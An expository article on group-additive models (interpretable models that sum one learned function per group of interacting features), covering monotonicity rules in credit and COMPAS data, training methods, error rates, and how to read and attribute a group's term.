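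Curves often flatten because of diminishing marginal effects. A borrower's first long delay is very informative, for instance, but the fifth adds little. If the slope of $f_\beta$ approaches zero without reaching it, $f_\gamma$ still has to be constant, provided the feature has no upper limit. On a bounded range, the slope of $f_\gamma$ only has to stay at or below the smallest slope of $f_\beta$. For example, if $f_\beta(x) = \log(1+x)$ on the range from 0 to 4, its slope falls from 1 to 0.2. Over this range, $f_\beta$ rises by 1.6, and $f_\gamma$ can rise by at most 0.8.

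Putting both features in one term removes the conflict. In $\log(1 + 2x_\beta + x_\gamma)$, both effects diminish, but the slope in $x_\beta$ is always twice the slope in $x_\gamma$ at the same point. This is possible because the features interact, so a large $x_\beta$ also reduces the effect of $x_\gamma$.

The rules can also add more features to a group. Suppose long and short delays from the past year share a term, and older short delays have their own curve. If recent short delays must weakly dominate older ones, the older curve cannot be steeper than the shared term at the same count of short delays, however many long delays the borrower has. Where many long delays flatten the shared term, the older curve must be flat too. Chen and Ye therefore put all three features in one group, which amounts to adding edges to the interaction graph based on the rules.

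Binary features are an exception because a yes/no feature has only one possible step, so its effect cannot diminish and the weak and strong versions coincide. An additive model satisfies both if the more important feature has the larger coefficient. In data on 299 heart failure patients, Chen and Ye required anemia, high blood pressure and diabetes each to count for at least as much as smoking, and needed no groups. Without this requirement, their additive model associated high blood pressure and diabetes with better survival.

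### A perfect fit that breaks the rule

The table gives the full version of Chen and Ye's credit example from the refit tests. No borrower in this example has one delay of each kind. The last column shows the additive model with the smallest maximum error on the observed records among those that obey the strong rule.

| Delays over 60 days | Delays of 30–59 days | True risk | Additive model | Additive model that obeys the rule |
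|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 1 (not observed) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.425 |

The ordinary additive model matches every observed record, but it predicts a risk of 0.5 for (1,1) and only 0.4 for (2,0). A borrower with one delay of each kind could therefore lower their predicted risk by letting the shorter delay run past 60 days. If borrowers do this, (1,1) stays rare and the error never shows up in the data.

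In Chen and Ye's modified refit test, both models must satisfy the monotonicity requirement. The second long delay adds only 0.1 to the true risk, while the first short delay adds 0.2. An additive model that meets this requirement must add at least as much risk for the second long delay as for the first short one. It therefore misses at least one observed risk by 0.025 or more, while a grouped model can match every observed risk.

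Even the modified test can miss this if it measures loss by AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions. The additive model that obeys the rule puts the five observed records in the same order as the true risks, so the test would find no loss. A test based on errors in the probabilities could find one.

### Late payments and juvenile charges

Chen and Ye's grouped model, the monotonic grove of neural additive models, adds up small neural networks, one for each group of features linked by strong rules and one for each remaining feature. Chen and Ye compared it with three other models on two data sets. The first covers 120,969 borrowers, about 7% of whom defaulted. The second is the COMPAS data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.

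| Model | AUC, credit | AUC, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted neural network | 79.5% | 71.9% |
| Additive, no monotonicity | 79.8% | 71.8% |
| Additive, individual and weak pairwise monotonicity | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| Grouped, with strong pairwise monotonicity | 80.2% | 71.9% |

A quarter of each data set was held out for testing. The credit test set contains roughly 2,100 defaults, so the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.6 percentage points. The differences between the models give little reason to prefer any of them.

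The additive and grouped models rank some individuals differently. In the credit data, each triple below counts a borrower's delays of 30–59 days, 60–89 days and 90 days or more. The additive model with weak monotonicity gives log-odds of 3.4 for (0,2,1) and 3.9 for (1,1,1), although the first record is more serious. The grouped model reverses the order, with 3.2 and 3.1. In the COMPAS data, the additive model gives 0.37 for two felonies and 0.50 for one felony plus one misdemeanor, while the grouped model gives 0.54 and 0.53.

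The cap on slopes explains the error. In the additive credit model, the first delay of 60–89 days adds 1.4, but the second adds only 0.3, less than the 0.8 for a first delay of 30–59 days. Gupta and colleagues offer a looser rule, range dominance, which only requires the more important feature to have the larger total effect over its range. The additive model already satisfies this rule, since its three curves rise by 1.0, 1.7 and 2.2 over counts from 0 to 2, but it still puts these borrowers in the wrong order.

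Grouping changed more than the two disputed records. Compared with having no delays, a single delay of 30–59 days adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default in the additive model and 1.7 in the grouped one, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and 5.5, respectively. This difference barely affects the AUC, but it would matter to borrowers with one short delay. The networks had only two hidden units, which may have contributed to the difference.

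On the COMPAS data, the grouped model satisfies the rule partly by being flat. It gives one misdemeanor and two felonies a score of 0.56, the same as three of each. Chen and Ye did not train an additive model under the strong rule. The experiments therefore show that weak monotonicity is not enough, but they don't measure how much accuracy an additive model would lose if it had to satisfy the strong rule.

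### A rule for the model

None of this is evidence of an interaction. Both models fit the data about equally well, and the features share a group only because someone chose the monotonicity rule. Supporters of such rules acknowledge this. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, calls the monotonicity constraint "normative rather than statistical" and considers a model that violates it inadmissible however well it predicts. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, treat individual monotonicity as an ethical rule. Their neural network, trained to predict who will pass the bar exam, penalized some students for higher grades. An additive model that never did so was about as accurate on test data (94.97% against 94.89%).

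A group required by a monotonicity rule should have a different label from a group found by testing for interactions. The required group does not depend on a tolerance or a random split of the data, but it is also not evidence of what causes defaults or crimes.

Chen and Ye argue that justice requires a felony to count for more than a misdemeanor. This is disputable, because the COMPAS model predicts reoffending, and a felony need not predict it more strongly than a misdemeanor does. In their additive model without monotonicity, the score falls from 0.41 for one felony to 0.37 for three, though few defendants have that many. Their choice between weak and strong monotonicity is also disputable. They apply only the weak version to recent and old delays, arguing that the effect of another delay depends on how many there already are, but this is equally true of long and short delays.

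Satisfying a monotonicity requirement does not make a model fair in other respects. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that monotonicity fixes the direction of effects but not the error rates for different parts of the population.

### Penalties and guarantees

Chen and Ye enforce the rules by adding penalties to the training loss. For a strong pairwise rule, the penalty is

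$$\lambda \int \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\gamma} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\beta}\right)^{2} dx,$$

which is positive wherever the less important feature has the steeper slope. They approximate the integral on an evenly spaced grid, train the model, increase $\lambda$ if any violation remains, and train again until the penalties vanish. Because the terms are additive, the grid only has to cover the features in one group. With five values per feature, that is 125 points for three features but almost ten million for ten.

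A penalty of zero on the grid does not rule out violations between grid points, and Chen and Ye say that certification is "not yet available" for their three kinds of monotonicity. Certification is easy for counts, since a program can check both strong rules for three counts from 0 to 4 in 160 comparisons. But the data preparation truncates counts above four, so the guarantee holds only up to that cutoff. If the model treats a fifth long delay as no change, a further short delay may still raise the score.

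For continuous features the problem is harder. In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, Alif and Afrin (2026) trained models on data divided among several parties and found that penalties made violations of individual monotonicity rare but did not eliminate them. They could certify only networks that were monotone by construction, and these were as accurate as the unconstrained ones. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking a trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness to small input changes, and is especially hard with sigmoidal activations, which Chen and Ye use.

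Guarantees for pairwise rules exist for other models. Gupta and colleagues use lattices, which store values on a grid and interpolate between them, so the strong rule becomes a finite list of linear inequalities. In practice, they found the rule too restrictive when each feature first passes through its own curve. According to TensorFlow's documentation, a trained lattice may not strictly satisfy the rule, in which case users should increase the number of correction steps. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2020), in *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines*, impose inequalities between slopes at finitely many points, with a margin large enough that the inequalities also hold between those points.

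Later work on neural networks has mostly concerned individual monotonicity. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) uses a bound on how fast a derivative can change to certify that it is positive everywhere. The same method should certify the strong pairwise rule when applied to the difference between two derivatives.

### Recoding the features

A simpler way to guarantee monotonicity can avoid the group altogether. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó note that requiring a function's slopes to be nonnegative and in a fixed order is equivalent to requiring ordinary monotonicity in partial sums of the features. In the credit data, these sums are the numbers of delays of at least 90, 60 and 30 days. Replacing a delay of 60–89 days with one of 90 days or more raises only the 90-day count. The strong rule therefore requires that the risk not fall when any one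 of these counts rises.

Any network that guarantees individual monotonicity can now guarantee the strong pairwise rule. An additive model with one increasing curve per cumulative count can too, even if the curves become flat. In the small table, suppose that 0, 1 and 2 delays over 60 days add 0, 0.1 and 0.1 to the risk, and that 0, 1 and 2 total delays add 0, 0.2 and 0.3. This model matches all five observed risks and gives (1,1) a risk of 0.4, the same as (2,0).

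The recoding also works for the grouped credit model. Chen and Ye list the model's scores for all 27 combinations of up to two delays of each kind. Adding the two curves below reproduces each score to within 0.1.

| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays of 90 days or more | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | | | | |
| All delays | 0 | 1.75 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.25 | 3.3 |

For these scores, two curves can replace a function of three features. The proposition forces a group only for the original counts, so cumulative counts are worth trying before accepting a group. The method needs features in the same units with a clear ranking, and it would impose more than a weak rule requires. Cumulative counts are also correlated because they overlap, so the data may not determine precisely how much each curve contributes to the risk.

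## Building and training a model with one term per group

After choosing the groups, a modeler gives each one its own function and fits the functions so that their sum predicts the outcome. In the bankruptcy data, Chen and Ye ended up with 31 linear terms, a curve for the logarithm of total assets ($x_{19}$) and a surface for the two interacting ratios, $x_{17}$ and $x_{22}$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in L} \beta_i x_i + f_{19}(x_{19}) + f_{17,22}(x_{17}, x_{22}).$$

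Here $p$ is the predicted probability of bankruptcy and $L$ contains the 31 features with linear terms. The curve and the surface are small neural networks. Chen and Ye call this kind of model a generalized grove of neural additive models.

### Fitting the terms

Chen and Ye train all the terms jointly. With log loss, the usual error measure for yes/no outcomes, the gradient for the parameters $\theta_r$ of a single term $f_r$ is

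$$(p - y)\,\frac{\partial f_r}{\partial \theta_r},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a bankrupt firm and 0 for a surviving one. The factor $p - y$ is the error of the whole model, so each term adjusts to what the others leave unexplained. The other factor depends only on the features in the term's own group. No weight connects the networks of different groups, so the model cannot learn an interaction between groups however long it trains.

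Statisticians fitted the first additive models by backfitting. Zhang and colleagues describe this as cycling repeatedly through the terms, refitting each one to the residuals of the others. The R package *neuralGAM* trains a separate network for each feature in this way. The same method works for groups, but it can be slow when features in different groups are correlated.

For example, suppose the true function is $x_1 + x_2$ and the two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Backfitting starts with $x_1$ alone and gives it a slope of 1.5, because $x_1$ also picks up part of the effect of $x_2$. It then gives $x_2$ a slope of 0.75. The second pass changes the slopes to 1.125 and 0.94, and both approach 1 with further passes. With a correlation of 0.95, it takes 46 passes to bring the slope of $x_1$ within 0.01 of 1. Joint training also slows down when the features are highly correlated.

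Software for pairwise terms often fits the model in stages instead. The Python package *dnamite* (Van Ness and Udell, 2025) trains the single-feature curves first and freezes them before adding pairs, so that adding an interaction does not change the curves. Disjoint groups don't need this protection, since each feature appears in only one term, and freezing would make the fit worse. In the example with correlation 0.5, it would fix the slopes at 1.5 and 0.75, and the model would miss 6% of the variance of a function it could otherwise represent exactly.

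### Choosing between lines, curves and groups

Chen and Ye first choose which features need a nonlinear term. They start from a linear model and let one more feature be nonlinear at a time, as long as this noticeably improves accuracy. They then test pairs of the selected features, form the groups, and train the linear terms, single-feature networks and group networks together.

However, a search that adds one feature at a time can miss interactions. In the running example, $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with independent features, the best curve for $x_2$ alone is a straight line with slope $2\mu_3$, where $\mu_3$ is the mean of $x_3$. A network for $x_2$ alone therefore fits no better than a linear term, and the same is true of $x_3$. The search would give all three features linear terms and never test the pair that interacts. One way to avoid this is to test for interactions before replacing curves with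 lines.

### Accuracy on three data sets

Chen and Ye compared four models on a single split of each data set, holding out a fifth of the records for testing. The garment data record the productivity of teams of factory workers on a scale from about 0 to 1.

| Model | Taiwanese credit, AUC | Polish bankruptcy, AUC | Garment productivity, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.721 | 0.677 | 0.151 |
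| Unrestricted neural network | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.142 |
| Additive, one network per feature | 0.759 | 0.885 | 0.140 |
| Grouped | 0.766 | 0.907 | 0.141 |

Only the bankruptcy model contains a group of more than one feature. The "grouped" model for the credit data has two curves and otherwise straight lines, so it is simpler than the additive model, and its higher AUC cannot come from an interaction. The higher AUC may come from fitting fewer functions, or from chance, since the test set contains about 1,300 defaults and the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.008.

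The evidence for grouping therefore rests on the bankruptcy data, where the surface for $x_{17}$ and $x_{22}$ raised the AUC from 0.885 to 0.907. The test set contains about 54 bankrupt firms, so moving one of them from the bottom of the risk ranking to the top would raise the AUC by about 1/54, or 0.019, almost as much as the surface did. If the errors of the two models have correlation 0.9, the gain is roughly 1.7 standard errors.

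The near tie between the grouped model and the unrestricted network is equally uncertain, because the test could easily miss a loss of 0.02. There is stronger evidence that the linear model is worse than the additive model, since the gap of 0.208 is about four standard errors even without allowing for the shared test set.

In the garment data, the RMSEs of the three nonlinear models differ by at most 0.002. With about 240 test records and roughly normal errors, each RMSE has a standard error of about 0.006. These results are consistent with the claim that a modeler can simplify a network without losing accuracy, but three small data sets with one split each are not enough to establish it.

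### Letting a network choose its groups

Some methods learn which features to group during training. Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, developed an early method of this kind because ordinary networks mix unrelated interactions. They trained ten networks on $y = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, with 10,000 data points each for training, validation and testing. With the usual penalties on large weights, the first hidden layer mostly kept the two products separate. In the second layer, nearly every unit that had learned either product combined all four features.

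They therefore divide the network into blocks after the first hidden layer. Each block has its own units, and only the final sum combines the blocks. With 100 units per layer and 20 equal blocks, the number of connections between two hidden layers falls from 10,000 to 500. The first layer can separate interactions because the weights into it reveal which features interact, as *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) found.

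Every feature has a gate into every block. A closed gate sets all of the feature's weights into that block to zero. If $\hat k_b$ is the number of open gates in block $b$ and $\tilde B$ is the number of blocks with at least one open gate, the training loss includes the penalty

$$\max\left\{\max_b \hat k_b - K,\; 0\right\} + \frac{\lambda}{\tilde B} \sum_b \hat k_b.$$

The user chooses $K$, the largest number of features a block may combine without incurring the extra penalty from the maximum. The average over blocks favors smaller blocks, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In the running example with $K = 2$, blocks for $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ have a penalty of $1.5\lambda$. Adding $x_1$ to the larger block as well would raise the penalty to $1 + 2\lambda$.

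A gate that is strictly open or closed has no useful gradient. Tsang and colleagues therefore use random gates that are almost always close to 0 or 1, and adjust their distributions by gradient descent. Once the largest block has at most $K$ features and its size has stabilized, they fix the gates, remove the penalty, and retrain the weights from new starting values to minimize prediction error alone.

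On the artificial function, this procedure separated the two products completely and predicted about as well as an ordinary network. Tsang and colleagues also tried it on real data. For the three data sets below, they used 20 blocks and five-fold cross-validation. The readmission data come from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, and the task is to predict which patients will return to intensive care within 30 days.

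| Model | Californian housing, RMSE | Bicycle rentals, RMSE | Readmission, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| One curve per feature | 0.506 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Curves and selected pairs (GA²M) | 0.435 | 0.307 | 0.73 |
| NIT, at most two features per block | 0.448 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| NIT, at most four features per block | 0.43 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.435 | 0.243 | 0.685 |
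| Unrestricted network | 0.445 | 0.22 | 0.771 |

The outcomes in the two regression tasks have variance 1, so the squared RMSE is the share of variance a model leaves unexplained. For bicycle rentals, this share is 30% for single curves, 10% for blocks of two, 6% for blocks of four and 5% for the unrestricted network. For housing, pairs are enough to match the unrestricted network. The readmission results vary by more than 0.01 between folds, so they hardly distinguish the neural models from one another or from the single curves.

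The blocks may share features, so the result is usually not group-additive. Tsang and colleagues plot every term of one readmission model with at most two features per block. The model uses 12 of the 40 features, in six curves and four pairwise surfaces. The lowest albumin level appears in two surfaces, once with the highest urea level and once with the highest magnesium level, and urea also has its own curve. Merging these terms would make the groups disjoint, and the model would then have one group of three features, two groups of two and five single features.

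They also trained the method to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of deer, using 3,072 pixel values as features. With 20 blocks of at most ten values, the model could use no more than 200 of them, yet its AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.860 for an unrestricted network. With blocks of up to 20 values, it matched the unrestricted network.

The method needs only one model, while testing every pair of features would need hundreds, but searching over $K$ and $\lambda$ adds many training runs. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find the right blocks, because training can settle in a local minimum. They judged the blocks on real data mainly by predictive accuracy, which is weak evidence that another training run would choose the same ones.

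### Trees restricted to one group

Su and Ding choose the groups before fitting the final model, using the pair search described in the section on forming groups. They build on Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that adds up many small trees and adjusts them one at a time using random proposals. In ordinary BART any tree can split on any feature, but Su and Ding assign each tree to a randomly chosen group and let it split only on that group's features. The final model has 200 trees, so with three groups, each group gets about 67.

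Across the 12 artificial functions, grouping reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 46% compared with ordinary BART. For $x_1x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$, the error fell from 0.73 to 0.57. Noise that no model can predict contributes 0.25 to each figure, so the avoidable error fell by a third, from 0.48 to 0.32. All 12 functions consist of single features and separate pairs, which is the structure the search looks for.

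In real data on the properties of about 100 concrete mixtures, grouping reduced the error for the three outcomes by 12%, 7% and 9%. The first reduction is only about one standard error, while the others are about two and five. The standard errors come from repeatedly resampling this one data set, so they probably understate how much the results would change with new data. Su and Ding assign trees to groups with equal probability, so a group with a complicated interaction gets no more trees on average than a group with a simple effect.

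### Later designs

Recent neural additive models have tended to improve the single-feature terms or relax additivity rather than divide the features into larger disjoint groups. *ProtoNAM* (2025) starts from the observation that neural additive models still do worse on tabular data than tree-based ones. Boosted trees restricted to each group's features would fit the same formula, so using a neural network for each group is more a convenience than a requirement.

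*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) combines several expert networks with weights that depend on the context, and lets the user control how far the model departs from additivity. If the weights can depend on any feature, any two features may interact, so the model's structure no longer guarantees a grouping as a group-additive model's does. Van Ness and Udell used only single-feature curves and pairwise terms, with gates that remove unneeded terms. Tsang and colleagues had earlier used gates in a similar way to remove features from blocks.

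### Why small groups need less data

Su and Ding expect grouping to help because each learner has a smaller problem to solve. The theory of nonparametric regression, which estimates functions without assuming a formula, makes this more precise. In the early 1980s Charles Stone showed how fast the error can shrink when the only assumption is that a function of $k$ features has $s$ derivatives. In the worst case, the mean squared error of the best method falls in proportion to

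$$n^{-2s/(2s+k)},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations. The exponent shrinks as $k$ grows because observations become sparse in many dimensions. Ten intervals per feature divide two features into 100 cells but ten features into ten billion.

In a group-additive model, the errors of the terms add up. As $n$ grows, the term with the slowest rate dominates the total, so $k$ is the size of the largest group, not the number of features. The table gives the rate for $s = 2$, ignoring constant factors.

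| Features in the largest group | Error at $n$ = 10,000 | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 2.4 times as much |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 2.8 times as much |
| 10 | 0.072 | 11 times as much |

By this calculation, a single function of ten features would need about two billion observations to reach the error that functions of pairs reach with 10,000. Splitting off a few single features reduces the error much less. In Sorokina and colleagues' robot arm, six of the eight joint angles form one group, so splitting off the other two only lowers the calculated error from 0.046 to 0.025.

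The gains in practice are far smaller than the table suggests. The formula describes the hardest smooth functions of $k$ features, which do not split into groups. A flexible method can also find part of the grouping without being told it, as BART does when some of its trees happen to use only one group's features. In Su and Ding's experiments, knowing the groups at most halved the total error. The advantage should be largest when data are scarce, which is also when the groups are hardest to find.

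### Error that more data cannot remove

If a model separates two features that interact, it cannot represent the true function, and no amount of data will correct this. In the running example with independent features of variance 1, a model that separates $x_2$ from $x_3$ has a mean squared error of at least 4, even with a billion observations. A group that is too large also adds error, but that error shrinks as data accumulate, although it may shrink very slowly.

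The strength of the interaction and the amount of data determine which mistake adds more error. Suppose ten features form three pairs and one group of four, and the outcome has variance 1. A modeler wrongly splits the group of four into two pairs and loses an interaction that contributes 2% of the variance. The table adds this loss to the rates for each group, again with $s = 2$ and all constants set to 1.

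| Observations | One group of ten | Correct groups | Group of four wrongly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.139 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

With 1,000 observations, a model with the wrong split predicts only slightly worse than one with the correct split, and still much better than one without groups. At about a million observations, the ungrouped model predicts as well as the wrongly split one. Beyond that, the wrongly split model hardly improves with more data, while the other two keep improving.

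A small tolerance for separating features is therefore more important in large data sets than in small ones, where weak interactions are hard to estimate anyway. A restriction of this kind can matter at ordinary sample sizes. In the bicycle data, which have about 17,000 records, limiting blocks to two features raised the unexplained variance from about 5% to about 10%.

A modeler who suspects that the groups separate interacting features can train the grouped model and an unrestricted one on increasingly large portions of the data. If the grouped model performs better at first but worse as the data grows, its groups probably separate features that interact. If the two models' performance converges, the groups may be right, or correlation between the features may be hiding a missing interaction, as it can in a refit test.

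## What can be read from a group's term

A reader can study each group's term in a group-additive model on its own, much like a single curve in an ordinary additive model. How much the reader can learn from a term depends mainly on how many features it contains.

### From a curve to slices

A term with one feature is a curve, and a term with two is a surface, which modelers usually draw as a heatmap. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) acknowledges that surfaces are harder to visualize and that using them trades some interpretability for accuracy.

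When a group has three or more features, no single plot shows its whole term. A reader has to fix all but one or two of the features and look at a slice. If each feature has ten levels, a group of $k$ features has $10^k$ cells.

| Features in the group | Cells | Plots needed to show every cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 curve |
| 2 | 100 | 1 heatmap or 10 curves |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 heatmaps |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 heatmaps |
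| 6 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 heatmaps |

Slices work well when the features have few levels. In the bicycle data, for example, two curves are enough to show the hour and the type of day. In the fitted model from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers predicted rentals by 353 on working days and raises them by 134 on days off. These changes differ by 487 rentals, the size of the mixed difference. Without an interaction, the curves would be parallel. Chen and Ye's three-feature credit term can also be shown in slices, since three small tables hold its scores for up to two delays of each kind.

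Larger groups also have less data per cell. Dividing the 7,027 Polish firms into tenths by each of the two interacting ratios gives cells with an average of 70 firms and 2.7 bankruptcies. A third feature, also divided into tenths, would reduce these averages to seven firms and 0.27 bankruptcies. A neural network still gives a value for every cell, and an ordinary heatmap does not show which values are based on little data.

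### What the data determine about a term

On the scale where the model adds its terms, moving the features of group $G$ from $a$ to $b$ changes the output by $f_G(b) - f_G(a)$, whatever values the other groups have. A reader can therefore find the group's joint effect exactly, as with a single curve. Only the overall height of the term is arbitrary.

To see why nothing else is arbitrary, let $R$ be all the features outside $G$, and suppose two models make the same predictions:

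$$f_G(x_G) + f_R(x_R) = \tilde f_G(x_G) + \tilde f_R(x_R).$$

Then $f_G - \tilde f_G = \tilde f_R - f_R$. The left side depends only on features in $G$ and the right side only on features in $R$. If every combination of values can occur, both sides must be constant.

König and colleagues prove this uniqueness under any one of three conditions:

- The features are discrete, and every combination of values of the two groups has positive probability.
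- The features have a probability density that is positive everywhere, and the functions take finitely many values, as they do in tree-based models.
- The density is positive everywhere and the functions are continuous, as they are in ordinary neural networks.

All three conditions fail if a feature in one group is an exact copy of a feature in another. Near-copies satisfy the conditions in theory but cause problems in real samples. Zhang and colleagues show this with an outcome that depends directly on $x_1$, $x_5$ and $x_6$, where $x_5$ is $x_3^2$ plus a little noise. A neural additive model with the three correct features had an RMSE of 0.528. Replacing $x_5$ with $x_3$ raised it to 0.539, an increase about as large as the variation between random seeds (about 0.01). The two models predict almost equally well but explain the outcome with different features.

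Their review therefore urges caution in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses, and favors giving experts several accurate models instead of one. The same caution applies to groups because a group's term describes the fitted model exactly, but an equally accurate model might use other features.

### Dividing a term among its features

It is harder to say how much each feature inside a group contributes. For any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

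$$x_2x_3 = \alpha\beta + \beta(x_2-\alpha) + \alpha(x_3-\beta) + (x_2-\alpha)(x_3-\beta).$$

The right side contains a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction. Changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changes all four parts but not their sum. The table shows two splits of the same prediction, at $x_2 = 4$ and $x_3 = 2$.

| Split | Constant | Effect of $x_2$ | Effect of $x_3$ | Interaction | Total |
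|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = \beta = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| $\alpha = \beta = 3$ | 9 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 8 |

With $\alpha = \beta = 0$, neither feature seems to have any effect of its own. With $\alpha = \beta = 3$, $x_2$ raises the output and $x_3$ lowers it by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues give another example that is easy to misread, $\min(x_1,x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$. They describe the individual effects as sloping downward and the interaction as increasing. But the same function equals

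$$0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|,$$

in which both individual effects slope upward.

The term's value at any point, the shape of every slice and all the mixed differences are the same however the term is split. No split is needed to find how the prediction changes when $x_2$ rises from 3 to 4 with $x_3$ at 2. Dividing the credit between $x_2$ and $x_3$ requires an additional rule, such as Shapley values.

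### Centering under a chosen distribution

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* requires an interaction to average zero in every slice. For a two-feature table, its algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the main effect for that row's feature value. It does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero. It then moves the averages of the main effects into the constant. One pass is enough when the weights are equal.

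The averages depend on how common each value is, so computing them requires choosing a distribution. For independent features, the rule sets $\alpha$ to the mean of $x_2$ and $\beta$ to the mean of $x_3$. This gives the upper row of the table if both means are 0 and the lower row if both are 3.

An example with two yes/no features shows how much this choice matters. Suppose one function is 1 when both features are present, and another is 1 when at least one is. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, each has a main effect of 0.5 in both functions. The interactions are also equal in size, but have opposite signs. If each feature is instead present a tenth of the time, its main effect is 0.1 in the "both" function and 0.9 in the "at least one" function.

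When features are correlated, it is not enough for each part to average zero over the whole data set. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Then two possible splits are

$$x_2x_3 = 0.5 + 0.5x_2 - x_3 + (x_2+1)(x_3-0.5),$$

$$x_2x_3 = 0.5 - 0.5x_2 + x_3 + (x_2-1)(x_3+0.5).$$

Every main effect and interaction here averages to zero, but the main effects have opposite signs in the two splits. Requiring a zero average in every slice rules out both splits.

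This problem also occurs in practice. Tan and colleagues mention a model of hospital data in which the curve for blood urea nitrogen changed substantially when researchers moved main effects out of the interaction terms.

### Pure interactions

As noted earlier, König and colleagues define the pure interaction between two groups, $J$ and $\bar J$, as the remainder $h = f - g$, where $g = g_J + g_{\bar J}$ is the group-additive function closest to $f$ in mean squared error. They prove that this is equivalent to

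$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid X_J] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[h \mid X_{\bar J}] = 0,$$

so neither group alone can predict any of the remainder. For two single features, this is the same as a zero average in every slice.

By the formula given with the refit tests, if the features are standard normal with correlation 0.5, the main effects of $x_2x_3$ are $0.4x_2^2$ and $0.4x_3^2$, apart from constants. If the correlation were zero, both would vanish. A purified plot therefore depends on the population as well as the function.

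To separate interaction from dependence, König and colleagues split the variance that two groups explain together into four parts: what each group explains alone, plus the variance of $h$, minus a correction for dependence between the main effects. In one example, students score 7 points if they did their homework or studied for at least ten hours, and −1 otherwise. Half the students did each, and the two features agree for three quarters of them. Each feature alone explains 9 units of variance, and both together explain

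$$9 + 9 + 3 - 6 = 15.$$

The 3 comes from the interaction and the 6 from dependence. Comparing accuracies would show only that the joint total is 3 less than the sum, which might suggest that the features merely duplicate each other.

The method was also applied to data on 6,496 wines. Leaving out residual sugar hurts predictions of quality considerably, although sugar alone predicts little. This apparent interaction is mainly due to correlation. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite relationships with quality. The correlation between sugar and quality is −0.03 overall, but it averages 0.17 among wines of similar density. Separate curves for sugar and density can represent these opposing effects, so this pattern alone is no reason to group the two features.

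In the Californian housing data, by contrast, most of the importance of longitude and latitude does come from interactions. (When the wine model contained only sugar and one other feature, interactions also played a larger role, because they partly replaced the missing features.)

### The importance of a group

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, measure how much a set of features contributes to a model's predictions. They add up the features' centered contributions for each record, take the absolute value and average over the $n$ training records:

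$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\sum_{i \in G} f_i(x_i^{(t)})\right|.$$

Contributions with opposite signs cancel before the absolute value. Suppose age raises a predicted risk, medication lowers it, and older patients take more medication:

| Patient | Age | Medication | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| D | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Average absolute value | 2 | 2 | 1 |

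The pair is less important than either feature alone. In general, a group's importance can range from zero to the sum of its members' importances. It reaches the sum when the contributions always have the same sign, as when two copies of a feature split its effect equally.

The user chooses the groups after training. The groups can overlap, and the features in a group need not interact. The formula adds only single-feature functions, so it leaves out any pairwise terms. In a group-additive model, one could instead average the absolute value of the group's centered term. This would include the interactions without dividing them among the features.

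Bosschieter and colleagues used data from 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents to predict a measure of depressive symptoms, which was positive in about 6% of visits. They sorted 154 features into nine groups by subject, such as sleep, personality and brain scans. Five groups were more important than the most important single feature, emotional stability. The life events and trauma group ranked first, though only five of its features were among the top 20. Many of its features are highly correlated, so each receives a small share of their common effect.

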